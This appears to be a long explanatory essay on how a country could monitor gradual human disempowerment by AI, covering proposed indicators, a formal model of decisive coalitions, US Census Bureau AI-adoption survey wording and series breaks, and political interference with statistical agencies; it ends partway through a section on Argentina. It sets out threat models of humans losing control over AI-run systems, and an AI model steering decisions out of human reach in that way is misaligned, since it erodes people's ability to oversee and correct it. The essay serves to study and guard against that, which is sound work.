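# Institutions that could monitor and report on human influence over AI-run systems

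## What would be monitored, and what makes a monitor effective

Human influence over a large system, such as an economy or a state, is the degree to which people's choices and needs shape what the system does. People may lose some of that influence as artificial intelligence takes over their work. An AI-run system is a part of the economy, government or culture in which AI makes or prepares most of the decisions. The people who used to make those decisions no longer have the leverage that came with the job. A step-by-step loss of this kind is called gradual disempowerment. Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the idea in January 2025 in the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. A version appeared later that year at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

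No single event would mark a loss of human influence over AI-run systems, so somebody would have to look for it. A monitor is a body that regularly gathers evidence on a question and publishes what it finds, and no monitor clearly has this job today. Statistical offices hold some of the evidence. The US Census Bureau, for example, asks firms whether they use AI. Safety institutes and auditors could gather more, and there are proposals for a new body. How well any of them would do the job depends first on what there is to measure.

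### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Institutions look after people partly because they need them, so they have a reason to do it even without goodwill. A firm needs workers and customers. A state taxes its citizens' wages, recruits them as soldiers and clerks, and relies on most of them to obey the law without being forced. If a government ignores its taxpayers for long enough, it runs out of money or of police willing to confront them. Cultures have also needed people to carry them on. The post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, though otherwise sceptical of Kulveit and colleagues, accepts their point that cultures have so far had to keep people productive, and therefore alive.

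AI could end firms' and states' need for people. A firm might replace its clerks with cheaper AI. Its competitors would then have to follow or lose business, and wages would shrink as a share of economic output. The state would then draw most of its revenue from AI profits and, *Position* argues, have little incentive to give its citizens a voice. It may also use AI to shape what citizens read and how they behave, making it harder for them to organise. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts in culture, because people form the values there that they later use to govern the economy and the state.

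People could lose influence over AI-run systems without an AI seizing anything. A manager, a minister or a reader picks the cheaper or better option, and each choice makes sense on its own. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend, the usual aim of alignment research, would not be enough to prevent this. Elections and board meetings could continue throughout. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes formal authority persisting after effective influence has gone, and counts the loss as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of reversing it.

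### The proposed indicators

An indicator is a number that a monitor tracks over time as a sign of something it cannot measure directly. Section 6.2 of *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes several. The economic indicators are AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. The cultural indicator is the share of widely consumed content created by people rather than AI. The indicator for the state is the complexity of legislation, a rough guide to whether people can still understand their laws without AI to explain them.

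Each of these measures has problems. National accounts divide income between labour and capital, so income from an AI system is recorded as its owner's profit. Firms keep no common register of major decisions, let alone one that records who actually made them. A monitor counting human-made content has to distinguish it from AI-made content, which gets harder as models improve. Legislation is the easiest to monitor because it is public, but statute books were growing long before AI could draft laws, so their growth can't simply be attributed to AI.

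Kulveit and colleagues concede that reference points are lacking, which is a deeper difficulty. Nobody measured human influence over an economy when that influence was beyond doubt, so a monitor could report that a number had changed without knowing how close it was to a dangerous level. They also don't assign the measuring to any institution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists their research priorities, which are to distinguish helpful assistance from the displacement of human influence, find the thresholds past which influence is critically compromised, and measure whether countermeasures work. A monitor would need the results of all three before its figures meant much. The paper also says that even for military systems alone, the concept still lacks a formal definition, and it warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until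 people had already ceded authority.

Measurement has since improved a little. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) concludes that no single indicator can capture AI's economic role, because the relevant figures belong to separate statistical domains: investment, adoption by firms, robot installations, data centres' electricity demand and labour market projections. Some of these series are well developed. Corporate AI investment, for instance, was $252.3 billion in 2024, but investment figures do not show who decides what.

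*Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer to that, for individuals. It examined a large number of real conversations with AI assistants and found some users who treated the AI as an authority and others who appeared to follow its scripts for personal, value-laden decisions word for word. The potential for disempowerment became more common over time in user feedback data, though the study could not determine why. These findings about individuals do not measure human influence across a society, because people could remain independent in how they use AI and still live in an economy that no longer needed them.

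Any overall score would also contain a value judgement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong effective influence), and acknowledges that somebody must first choose which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. The scale also does not show how influence is spread among people, which may be the more awkward question for a monitor that answers to a government.

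### Counting who can decide

The most precise proposal comes from RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) starts from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Its central concept is the decisive coalition, a group whose members, if they agree, get their way whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. The paper proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

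A small example shows how this works. Take a committee of five people that awards public contracts by majority vote. Any three members are decisive. There are ten ways to pick three from five, so the committee has ten minimal coalitions, all of them wholly human. (The five groups of four and the full committee are decisive as well, which makes sixteen in all.)

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which AI erodes this arrangement. In one, human disenfranchisement, fewer people decide. If the ministry abolishes two of the five seats and automates their work, any two of the remaining three people can carry a vote. The number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three, and a bidder has to win over two people instead of three.

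In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain a say of their own. Suppose the committee keeps five seats and the ministry hands them to AI systems one at a time:

| AI seats | Human seats | Minimal coalitions: all human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Human control declines unevenly as seats pass to AI members one at a time. The first transfer removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. After the second, the remaining people can still carry a vote without AI support, but only if all three agree. After the third, they cannot, and the AI members no longer need any human votes. The size of a minimal coalition stays at three throughout, so a monitor that tracked only size would record no change. Human control is weaker still if the AI members are copies of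 one model and vote alike. Two such members decide the outcome whenever the three people split.

The third pathway, AI agenda control, does not change the voting. All five members are human again, but an AI system narrows twenty bids to a shortlist of three before they vote. Any group of members that could decide the vote before still can, but even a unanimous committee cannot award the contract to any of the seventeen bidders it never saw. Boudreaux, in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls this the most subtle of the three mechanisms. A monitor would detect it only by starting its count from all twenty bids, which would require the shortlisting system's records.

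The model also has a formal end state, in which one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Social choice theorists call this an oligarchy. *Graph Aggregation* (2016), a mathematical treatment of collective decisions, defines an oligarchic rule as one whose winning coalitions are a single group and every larger group that contains it. The definition does not require AI, so three generals who must agree on everything, and need nobody else, satisfy it. The last row of the table does not satisfy it so long as the five AI members vote independently, even though no human has any say there. Distance from the end state is therefore a poor measure by itself, and a monitor would also have to look at who is in the coalitions.

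Moon and Boudreaux hold that their metrics apply to a wide variety of decision processes. That is plausible for boards, courts and parliaments, which have seats and written rules, but much less clear for a market. Someone would first have to decide who "votes" on the level of rents, and different answers would give different counts. In the interview, Boudreaux suggests looser signs that are easier to collect: how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether an AI has authority over one task or many. These also need careful interpretation, since overrides, for example, become rarer both when the AI improves and when people stop checking.

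Moon and Boudreaux want organisations and governments in general to track the human share of decisive coalitions over time. They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. They mention the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, as a body that could treat coalition composition as one more dimension of AI risk. RAND itself was developing "agency audits" of new AI models in June 2026, but nobody yet has a standing duty to run them.

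### Whether people would let it happen

The case for monitoring depends on the danger being real. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios do not explain why the loss of human influence would continue unchecked. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that reinforces disempowerment but none that restrains it. People have pushed back against new technology before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that a single smooth worldwide decline is unlikely because the institutions of the European Union, China and the United States differ so much.

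This criticism is fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolt only briefly and, on Jedlička's reading, assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. The history of the British crown also supports him, since English kings lost power partly by force, with one executed and another deposed.

A defender can answer that resistance needs a visible target. The textile workers could see the loom and smash it, but a shortlist gives people no machine to attack, and Boudreaux expects the loss of agency to feel like a convenience, even a relief. If *Memetic Capture* is right that culture supplies the values by which people judge everything else, then cultural drift may change what people want, and they seldom riot against getting what they want. Jedlička himself notes that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect. These points don't show that resistance would fail,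 only that it might come late. Jedlička partly agrees, allowing that some paths may end in disempowerment and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long while before sudden unrest interrupted them.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post of self-described very rough notes, raises a different doubt. It argues that people will still own capital and hold office after their wages have gone, so a few humans becoming very powerful is more likely than everyone losing power. Its guess is that the disempowerment of everyone, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It adds that society would have time to understand a slow problem and respond as it emerges.

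If the first point is right, a monitor must report whose influence it is measuring, because on some metrics a country where forty people decide everything through obedient machines is entirely under human control. The critics need a monitor at least as much as the pessimists do, since the second point depends on somebody seeing the problem emerge, and Jedlička's restraining feedback depends on the public noticing a change before it can push back.

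### Four tests, and the way from data to an answer

A monitor can know a great deal without changing anything, so the first test of a candidate is its mandate, meaning what it is legally or formally assigned to do. A body that studies human influence only out of interest can stop when its interests or funding change.

A monitor is independent when its leaders, budget, methods and publications are protected from anyone its findings may embarrass. The budget is easy to underrate. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that visible crises draw money and analysts away from slow, invisible risks until preventive bodies can no longer function, and proposes constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change. The pattern is familiar from long-term units that have lost staff to emergencies, but the paper's evidence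 is a simulation, which illustrates the mechanism without showing how strong it is in practice.

Data powers are the legal ability to compel firms or government offices to hand over information. The last test is whether there is a duty to respond, which legally obliges a government or regulator to answer the monitor's report, usually by a deadline. Under a demanding version called "comply or explain", the body addressed must follow a recommendation or publish its reasons for not doing so. Without a duty to respond, there is only descriptive monitoring, which is reporting that obliges nobody to act. Descriptive monitoring can still have force. For example, unemployment figures have helped to bring down governments.

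The tests apply at different stages between collecting the raw data and reporting the answer. Suppose a monitor wants to report the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. It needs firms' records of who or what made each decision. Without the power to demand those records, it will get them only from firms that volunteer, which are likely to be the ones with the least to hide.

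Next, the monitor must turn the records into an indicator. Suppose that, of 1,000 decisions, AI made 150 with no human involved, people approved AI recommendations within a minute in another 600, and people deliberated properly over the remaining 250. AI's share is 15% if the quick approvals count as human decisions, and 75% if they count as AI decisions. A government that prefers the lower figure will favor the definition that produces it, so the monitor's independence has to cover its methods. If the monitor changes the definition in its third year, when a trend is just starting to emerge, it creates a series break, and the new figures can't be compared with the old ones.

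The monitor must then assess what the measurements mean. If the share doubles from 15% to 30%, that may mean banks have got better at stopping fraud, or that no person now reads job applications. The monitor has to say which, but without thresholds or reference points, a cautious one will publish the number without interpreting it. The monitor's mandate may not allow it to go further and recommend action, since statistical offices do not usually tell ministers what to do. A body that may make recommendations can still fail by making them so vague that a minister can comply without changing anything, as with advice to "consider strengthening human oversight".

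The last step is to require the government to respond to the report. Where the law sets no deadline, a government can ignore a report until the next one replaces it. A "comply or explain" rule requires a response, but a ministry can satisfy it with boilerplate unless a parliament, a court or a newspaper reads the explanation and challenges it.

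## National statistical offices and the US Census Bureau's question on AI use

National statistical offices are the government bodies that count a country's people, firms, jobs and output. They maintain registers of nearly every business and have long experience keeping definitions consistent while the things they describe change. Several now ask firms about AI. The US Census Bureau asks most often, through its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, and its trouble with one question is a good guide to what official statistics could contribute to monitoring human influence.

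### The survey and its two-week cycle

The Bureau launched the survey in July 2022 to collect quick data on sales, hiring, prices and demand. Since September 2023 it has covered almost all private nonfarm businesses with employees. Each year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses and divides it into six panels of about 200,000, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). A different panel gets the questionnaire every two weeks, so each firm gets it every twelve weeks.

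Answering is voluntary, and about one firm in ten responds, or some 20,000 firms per round in late 2025. The Bureau weights the replies to match the sample by state, industry and number of employees, but this cannot correct for other differences between firms that respond and firms that don't. If small accountancy firms that like new software are also more likely to fill in an online form, for example, the estimate of AI use will be too high, and the weighting will not reveal the error.

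The survey does not cover public administration, the postal service or the central bank, so a monitor would need other sources to learn who makes decisions in government.

In September 2023 the Bureau added two questions on AI. The main one was whether the business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services", and the other was whether it expected to within six months. The share of firms that reported using AI rose from 3.7% at first to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026).

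### The series break of November 2025

The Bureau had worded the question narrowly to capture substantial uses of AI and leave out things like drafting emails. It then tested the wording in cognitive interviews, in which respondents answer a draft question and explain how they arrived at their answer. A *Cognitive Interviewing Protocol* for an AI question of this kind has the interviewer ask respondents what a phrase means to them and whether they would need to check records or ask a colleague to answer.

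In the interviews, the phrase "producing goods or services" confused some respondents. Some did not think their business produced either, so they assumed the question did not apply to them. Others answered no but later mentioned AI tools they used for hiring, accounting or project management. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes these findings from the Bureau's own account of the change. The omission of hiring matters most for human influence, since a firm could have let software screen all its job applicants and still truthfully answered no.

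On 17 November 2025 the Bureau began asking instead about AI "in any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose by roughly eight percentage points to about 18%. Under the old wording, the rate had risen only 3.9 points in the year to September, so most of the jump must have come from the new wording. A government shutdown had also stopped the survey for three rounds just before the change, and the Bureau did not later collect the missing answers.

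Industry results in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note from the Federal Reserve Board, suggest that the Bureau could not have kept one series by scaling up the old figures. When the question changed, reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. A statistician would have to multiply the old figure by about 1.5 in the first industry and 2.6 in the second, with no assurance that either number held for earlier years. The Bureau therefore started a new series, with a series break between it and the old one.

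Ramp's economist, who supported the change, reports that a Census economist working on the survey opposed it because it broke the series that had tracked adoption since 2023. Both had reasonable positions, and the Bureau could have accommodated them by giving each wording to half of every panel for a few months. This would have helped link the old and new series. In a simple random sample of 20,000, it would have raised the standard error of an 18% estimate only from about 0.3 to 0.4 of a percentage point.

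The new series rose steadily from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the Bureau's results by the consultant Kent Applied. The Bureau then reworded the question again, this time to ask about "Super Intelligence", because of a presidential order that Willison describes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

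### Why estimates for the same months run from 18% to 78%

At the end of 2025, official and semi-official figures for American AI use differed by more than a factor of four. Allen compares the Census Bureau's survey with the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks individuals whether they use generative AI in their jobs, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which questions business executives. Census researchers have since recalculated the Bureau's figure, giving large firms more weight, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026).

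| Survey | Use that counts | Who counts for how much | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook | AI in any business function | Every firm equally | 18% |
| Business Trends and Outlook | AI in any business function | Firms by number of employees | 32% |
| Real-Time Population | Generative AI in one's own job | Every worker equally | 41% |
| Business Uncertainty | Large language models | Firms by number of employees | 54% |
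| Business Uncertainty | Any of seven kinds of AI | Firms by number of employees | 78% |

Weighting firms by their number of employees can greatly change a result. If 99 firms have ten employees each, one has a thousand, and only the large one uses AI, then 1% of firms use AI, but about half of all employees work for a firm that does. Employment in the US is also concentrated in large firms. Those with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms and employ 56% of the workforce.

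Allen attributes most of the spread to such differences in who is in the sample and what the survey counts. The recalculated Census figure suggests that they explain less than he thought. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting by employment raises the Bureau's result from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points between the lowest and highest estimates. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that even among firms with at least 250 employees, only 37% reported using AI. The Atlanta survey still gives 69.4% when every respondent is counted equally.

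Differences in the question and in who answers it probably explain much of the gap. The Atlanta survey gives executives a list that includes robotics and data processing with machine learning, and a list helps people remember. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency, as Allen suggests. In the Census Bureau's survey, 10–11% of respondents answer "do not know".

Employees know of some AI use that their firms do not know about or do not report. In March 2026, about 55% of American workers reported in a Census household survey that they had used AI on the job for at least one of eleven tasks, according to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*. The Bureau's business survey that month found AI use at about 19% of firms. The household figure covers any past use, and 30% of those users had not used AI in the previous week, which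 leaves about 39% of all workers who had.

Payment records avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on respondents' memory or on what they take "AI" to mean. Ramp, which sells company cards and spending software, found that 46.6% of the businesses in its data paid for AI in December 2025. Ramp has a commercial interest in an index that draws attention to its data, and its customers chose Ramp, so they are not a random sample of American businesses. The method also misses free tools, and Ramp thinks it undercounts Google's Gemini for that reason.

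*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest survey of executives, conducted with central banks between November 2025 and January 2026. It covered nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. More than 90% reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while American employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

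A monitor could defend using any of these figures if it stated which one. The employment-weighted figures have an advantage for measuring human influence, because a decision by an employer of 50,000 people affects more people than a decision by a corner shop. But the figures of 69% of firms and 1.5 hours a week come from the same respondents, and they give very different impressions of how much AI is used.

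### Finland and the United Kingdom

European statistical offices ask about AI once a year and mostly leave out firms with fewer than ten employees. The Brussels Times reports in *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, with national rates ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. These rates are not comparable with the US rate, which includes smaller firms. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees.

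In spring 2026, 55% of Finnish firms used AI, up 17 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). The share was 96% in publishing and information services, compared with 80% in information and communication the year before. Part of that rise may come from firms changing category, because the agency adopted a new industrial classification in between.

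Unlike the American headline question, the Finnish survey also covers whether firms have documented any guidelines, practices or procedures for using AI. The share that have is 27%, up 12 points in a year. The agency's Finnish-language release, Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), reports that 68% of firms with 100 or more employees have such documents, against 16% of those with ten to nineteen. Since 55% of firms use AI, at least 28% of all Finnish firms use it without any written rules.

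Asking whether a firm has documented rules for using AI is a modest step toward measuring human influence. A firm without rules has probably never settled which decisions a person must make, but a firm with documented rules may not have either, since they may only tell staff not to paste customer data into a chatbot. Statistics Finland treats the answer as a sign of how mature a firm's use of AI is, and it can't support much more than that.

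In the United Kingdom, a ministry runs the main dedicated survey. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) is based on 3,503 telephone interviews with businesses between January and April, and on 50 longer follow-up interviews. It includes sections on firms' AI policies and on human input or oversight, so it comes closer to showing who decides than the American headline rate does.

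The survey is partly meant to help the government achieve the objectives of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, and the department that published the plan commissioned the first wave. A ministry that wants firms to adopt AI has no obvious reason to falsify a figure on human oversight, but it can drop an unwelcome question from the next wave more easily than a statistical office could. That is a problem because monitoring requires asking the same question for many years.

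The Office for National Statistics (ONS), Britain's statistical office, is working on measuring AI in monetary terms instead. Its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out a plan for a thematic account of AI, which would gather in one place the entries on AI that the national accounts scatter across products and industries. The work does not yet have the status of official statistics. The international rules that Britain currently follows for calculating GDP date from 2008 and treat software and research as assets, but they do not mention AI by name. An update to the rules agreed in 2025 adds AI.

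If the ONS succeeds, it will come close to measuring AI's share of GDP, one of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues proposed. The plan lists residency and economic ownership among the difficulties, and these could make the result misleading. If a British insurer settles its claims with a model that an American company runs, the fee is an import, which GDP leaves out. AI's share of British output could then stay low even though a model abroad decides which of the insurer's claims are paid.

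### Two questions about who decides

All these surveys measure adoption. A lender that uses AI to tidy its letters and a lender whose model refuses loans on its own both answer yes, and they count equally toward the adoption rate. If the first lender gradually hands its loan decisions to a model, its answer does not change. The problem grows as adoption approaches 100%. In an industry with 96% adoption, the rate can hardly rise further, however much authority firms give to AI.

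The Census Bureau also runs an occasional, more detailed AI supplement. Between November 2025 and February 2026, about 117,000 businesses answered its questions on fifteen business functions. Bonney and colleagues found that among businesses using AI, 45% used it in strategy and business development, and 66% used it only to assist with tasks and not to replace any. The 66% figure is reassuring, but "assist" covers both a manager who questions a draft and one who signs it unread. Tabarrok notes that 95.7% of firms in the supplement reported that AI had not changed their total employment. This is also weak evidence about human influence, because a firm can keep all its staff and still let software make their decisions.

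Two further questions would come closer. One could ask, *In the last three months, how did this business usually decide which job applicants to turn down?* The possible answers would be: a person decided without AI; a person decided after seeing an AI score or recommendation; an AI tool decided and a person checked some of the results; an AI tool decided and nobody checked; the business turned nobody down; and "do not know". The Bureau could ask the same about setting prices and choosing suppliers. Asking about one ordinary decision at a time avoids the phrase "major corporate decisions", which firms would interpret differently.

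The other question could read: *If the AI tools used for these decisions stopped working tomorrow, could current staff make them for a month?* Firms would choose from "yes, at the usual pace", "yes, but more slowly", "only with new staff or outside help", "no" and "do not know". This follows Moon and Boudreaux's advice that organisations should test whether they can restore human decision-making. It would also distinguish firms that use AI for convenience from those that no longer have anyone who knows how to do the work.

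Neither question is ready to use. Cognitive interviews would have to find out what respondents mean by "a person decided". If a firm chooses the second answer when a manager has rejected two hundred applicants with one click, the Bureau would need to split that answer, perhaps by whether anyone opened the applications. Interviewers would also have to find out who fills in the form, since a bookkeeper may know nothing about recruitment. Some respondents will not know that AI is involved. The Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) warns that specialised software can contain AI without its users realising.

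The question about a breakdown has a different weakness, because it asks managers to predict, and few like to admit that their staff could not cope. The Bureau could check the answers against what happened at firms that have had a real outage. For the question about applicants, it could ask volunteers to compare their answers with the logs of their recruitment software. It should then test rival wordings on different halves of a panel before choosing one, to avoid repeating the break of 2025.

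Sample size would limit how finely the results could be broken down by industry. If 1% of firms let AI reject applicants with nobody checking, about three firms would report it in an industry with 300 respondents, and the standard error would be more than half the estimate. The Bureau suppresses results that uncertain. Pooling all six panels, as it did for the supplement, would reduce the error.

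Before adding questions, the Bureau must ask the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, for permission and allow 30 days for public comment, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025).

### Confidential answers and a figure without a duty to respond

Some business surveys are mandatory, so they also reach firms with something to hide. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey is voluntary, but the Bureau's Annual Business Survey, which has asked about AI in some years, is mandatory. Finland's survey of technology use is statutory and based on EU regulations, according to Statistics Finland's *Use of information technology in enterprises*.

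Compulsion makes firms reply, but statistical offices rely on confidentiality to get candid answers. The Census Bureau tells respondents in its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS)* that US law allows it to use their answers only to produce official statistics and bars it from releasing anything that could identify a business. In Finland, researchers need a licence to work with the survey data and see it only in unidentifiable form, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office.

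The Census Bureau cannot pass a firm's answers to a regulator. A firm whose software rejects job applicants with no human check, and whose lawyers suspect that this breaks employment law, might therefore tell the Bureau the truth, which would be foolish if the Bureau could share it. This confidentiality lets the monitor collect an honest total, but it also prevents anyone from using the answer against the firm. A statistical office could report, for example, that 4% of large employers let software reject applicants with no human check, but it could not tell a labour inspector which employers do so.

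The confidentiality rule restricts publication most where a few firms dominate. If three companies make most of the decisions in a market, a published figure for that market would reveal what each of them does, so the office has to withhold it or merge it into a larger category. A loss of human influence may do the most damage in these markets. A monitor that wanted to name companies would need its own powers to collect data, separate from the statistical system, and would have to accept more guarded answers from them.

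Official figures can also be public, prominent and alarming without obliging anyone to act. One example is labour's share of US income, which is employees' pay and benefits as a fraction of all income earned in production. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes both amounts every quarter. Labour's share would probably shrink if firms came to need people less, but it would also shrink if profits rose for other reasons, and it had been falling for decades before firms could use chatbots.

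Nobody in government has to say which explanation is right. The law could require it, since American statutes already attach consequences to some statistics. For example, Social Security pensions rise each year with the consumer price index, and the increase doesn't need the president's approval. No statute attaches consequences to labour's share of income, and the Treasury secretary doesn't have to explain to Congress why it has fallen.

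## Political interference with statistical agencies

A government that dislikes a statistic can ignore it or interfere with the office that produces it. Governments also sometimes disrupt statistics unintentionally, as in October 2026, when a US presidential order changed the Census Bureau's question on AI use although nobody had complained about the answers.

### The "Super Intelligence" question

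President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. It requires the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Trump calls the new name more accurate. A marketing professor quoted in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) thinks the White House fears that a backlash against AI and data centres could stifle economic growth. Neither motive concerns measurement. The order affected the Census Bureau's questionnaire because the bureau is part of the Commerce Department, which answers to the president.

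From 19 October the Bureau asked firms whether they had used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The words in brackets probably kept the question usable, but they seem to conflict with the order, which forbids agencies to "acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting", as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The order sets no deadline for the switch, and some agencies still wrote "AI" in December, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The Bureau switched after twenty days, fewer than the thirty it must allow for public comment before adding a question.

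Under the AI wording, 10–11% of businesses answered "do not know". After the wording changed, the share was 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). Sampling error is unlikely to explain a rise of about three points, since the standard error in a simple random sample of 20,000 would be about a quarter of a point.

The rise in the uncertain share doesn't prove that the new name confused anyone. Every firm got the new wording at once, so there is no comparison group. Willison shows that the Bureau also replaced the examples in the question, which were mostly techniques, such as machine learning and voice recognition, with uses, such as forecasting, pricing and customer service. A bookkeeper who reads "forecasting or pricing" may start to wonder about software she had never thought of as AI. The uncertain share may also have been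 rising already, as suppliers built AI into ordinary office programs.

The share of firms answering yes barely moved. In Kent Applied's tabulation, it was 24.6% in the last round before the change, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. It had been growing by a little over half a point per round since late July, and on that trend it would have reached about 25.2% and 25.7%. The shortfall of a point or less is not much more than sampling error could produce.

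If "do not know" rose while "yes" held steady, "no" must have fallen. Firms that would have answered "no" may have become unsure, or the odd name may have moved some firms from "yes" to "do not know" while the more concrete examples moved as many from "no" to "yes". The Bureau could find out which happened, because most of the firms that answered in October had seen the old wording twelve weeks earlier, in July. It could count how many firms switched from one answer to another between July and October and compare that with the switching between April and July.

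The Bureau changed the wording of the question twice in a year. It made the first change in November 2025 because respondents had misunderstood it, and the second because the president preferred a different word.

### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, produces US figures on jobs and consumer prices. On 1 August 2025 it reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates of jobs added in May from 144,000 to 19,000 and in June from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000. Within hours, President Trump ordered the firing of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, whom the Senate had confirmed by 86 votes to 8 the year before. Without offering evidence, he said the figures were rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad, and accused her of having faked jobs figures before the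 2024 election to help Kamala Harris.

A BLS commissioner has little opportunity to falsify the jobs figures. Career staff collect payroll counts from more than 100,000 businesses and government agencies and calculate the estimates, and the commissioner sees the finished numbers a day or two before publication. William Beach, whom Trump appointed commissioner in his first term, explained this publicly and called the dismissal groundless. A commissioner who wanted false figures would need many civil servants to cooperate and keep quiet. BLS also checks its estimates once a year against the tax records that nearly all employers file for unemployment insurance, and this check would reveal a large falsification.

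The dates don't fit the charge about the election either. In August 2024, eleven weeks before the vote, McEntarfer's agency announced that it had probably overcounted jobs by 818,000, a number Trump then used in his campaign.

BLS revises its job figures because it publishes the first estimate before all employers have replied, then recalculates it twice as late replies arrive. A small error in the total can be a large share of the monthly change. The United States had about 160 million payroll jobs in mid-2025, so a correction of 258,000 was 0.16% of the total, but it removed nearly nine-tenths of the growth that BLS had first reported for May and June.

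The administration had no good grounds for claiming that BLS rigged its figures, but it did have grounds for criticizing their quality. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, argued that the revisions had become too large and that BLS had not explained them well. Response rates had fallen from about 60% before the pandemic to under 45% by 2025 for the payroll survey of employers, and from over 80% to under 70% for the household survey, which is used to calculate the unemployment rate. BLS also made mistakes in 2024, when it put inflation data online half an hour early and, on another occasion, told several banks about a revision by telephone before publishing it. A president could reasonably want the agency to be better run. But statistical agencies usually address falling response rates by spending more on following up with nonrespondents, and the administration had proposed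 cutting BLS's budget by about 8%.

Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Antoni had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report until BLS corrected its methods. Economists of both parties objected, and the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September 2025. The deputy commissioner, William Wiatrowski, ran the agency in the meantime. In January 2026 Trump made a far more conventional choice, Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at BLS.

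Five weeks after the dismissal, BLS reported only 22,000 new jobs for August and revised June's small gain to a loss. It then announced that it had probably overcounted jobs by 911,000 in the year to March 2025. The staff evidently went on as before, but the dismissal made good news less credible, because a reader who sees a strong jobs report now has to wonder whether someone at BLS was afraid to publish a weak one.

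### Argentina and Greece

Argentina's government altered the country's inflation figures. In January 2007 it removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. She had refused to give the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, the confidential list of shops that supplied prices. Her replacements used officially agreed prices for some goods instead of what shoppers paid, and in 2008 INDEC cut the number of products in the index by about half.

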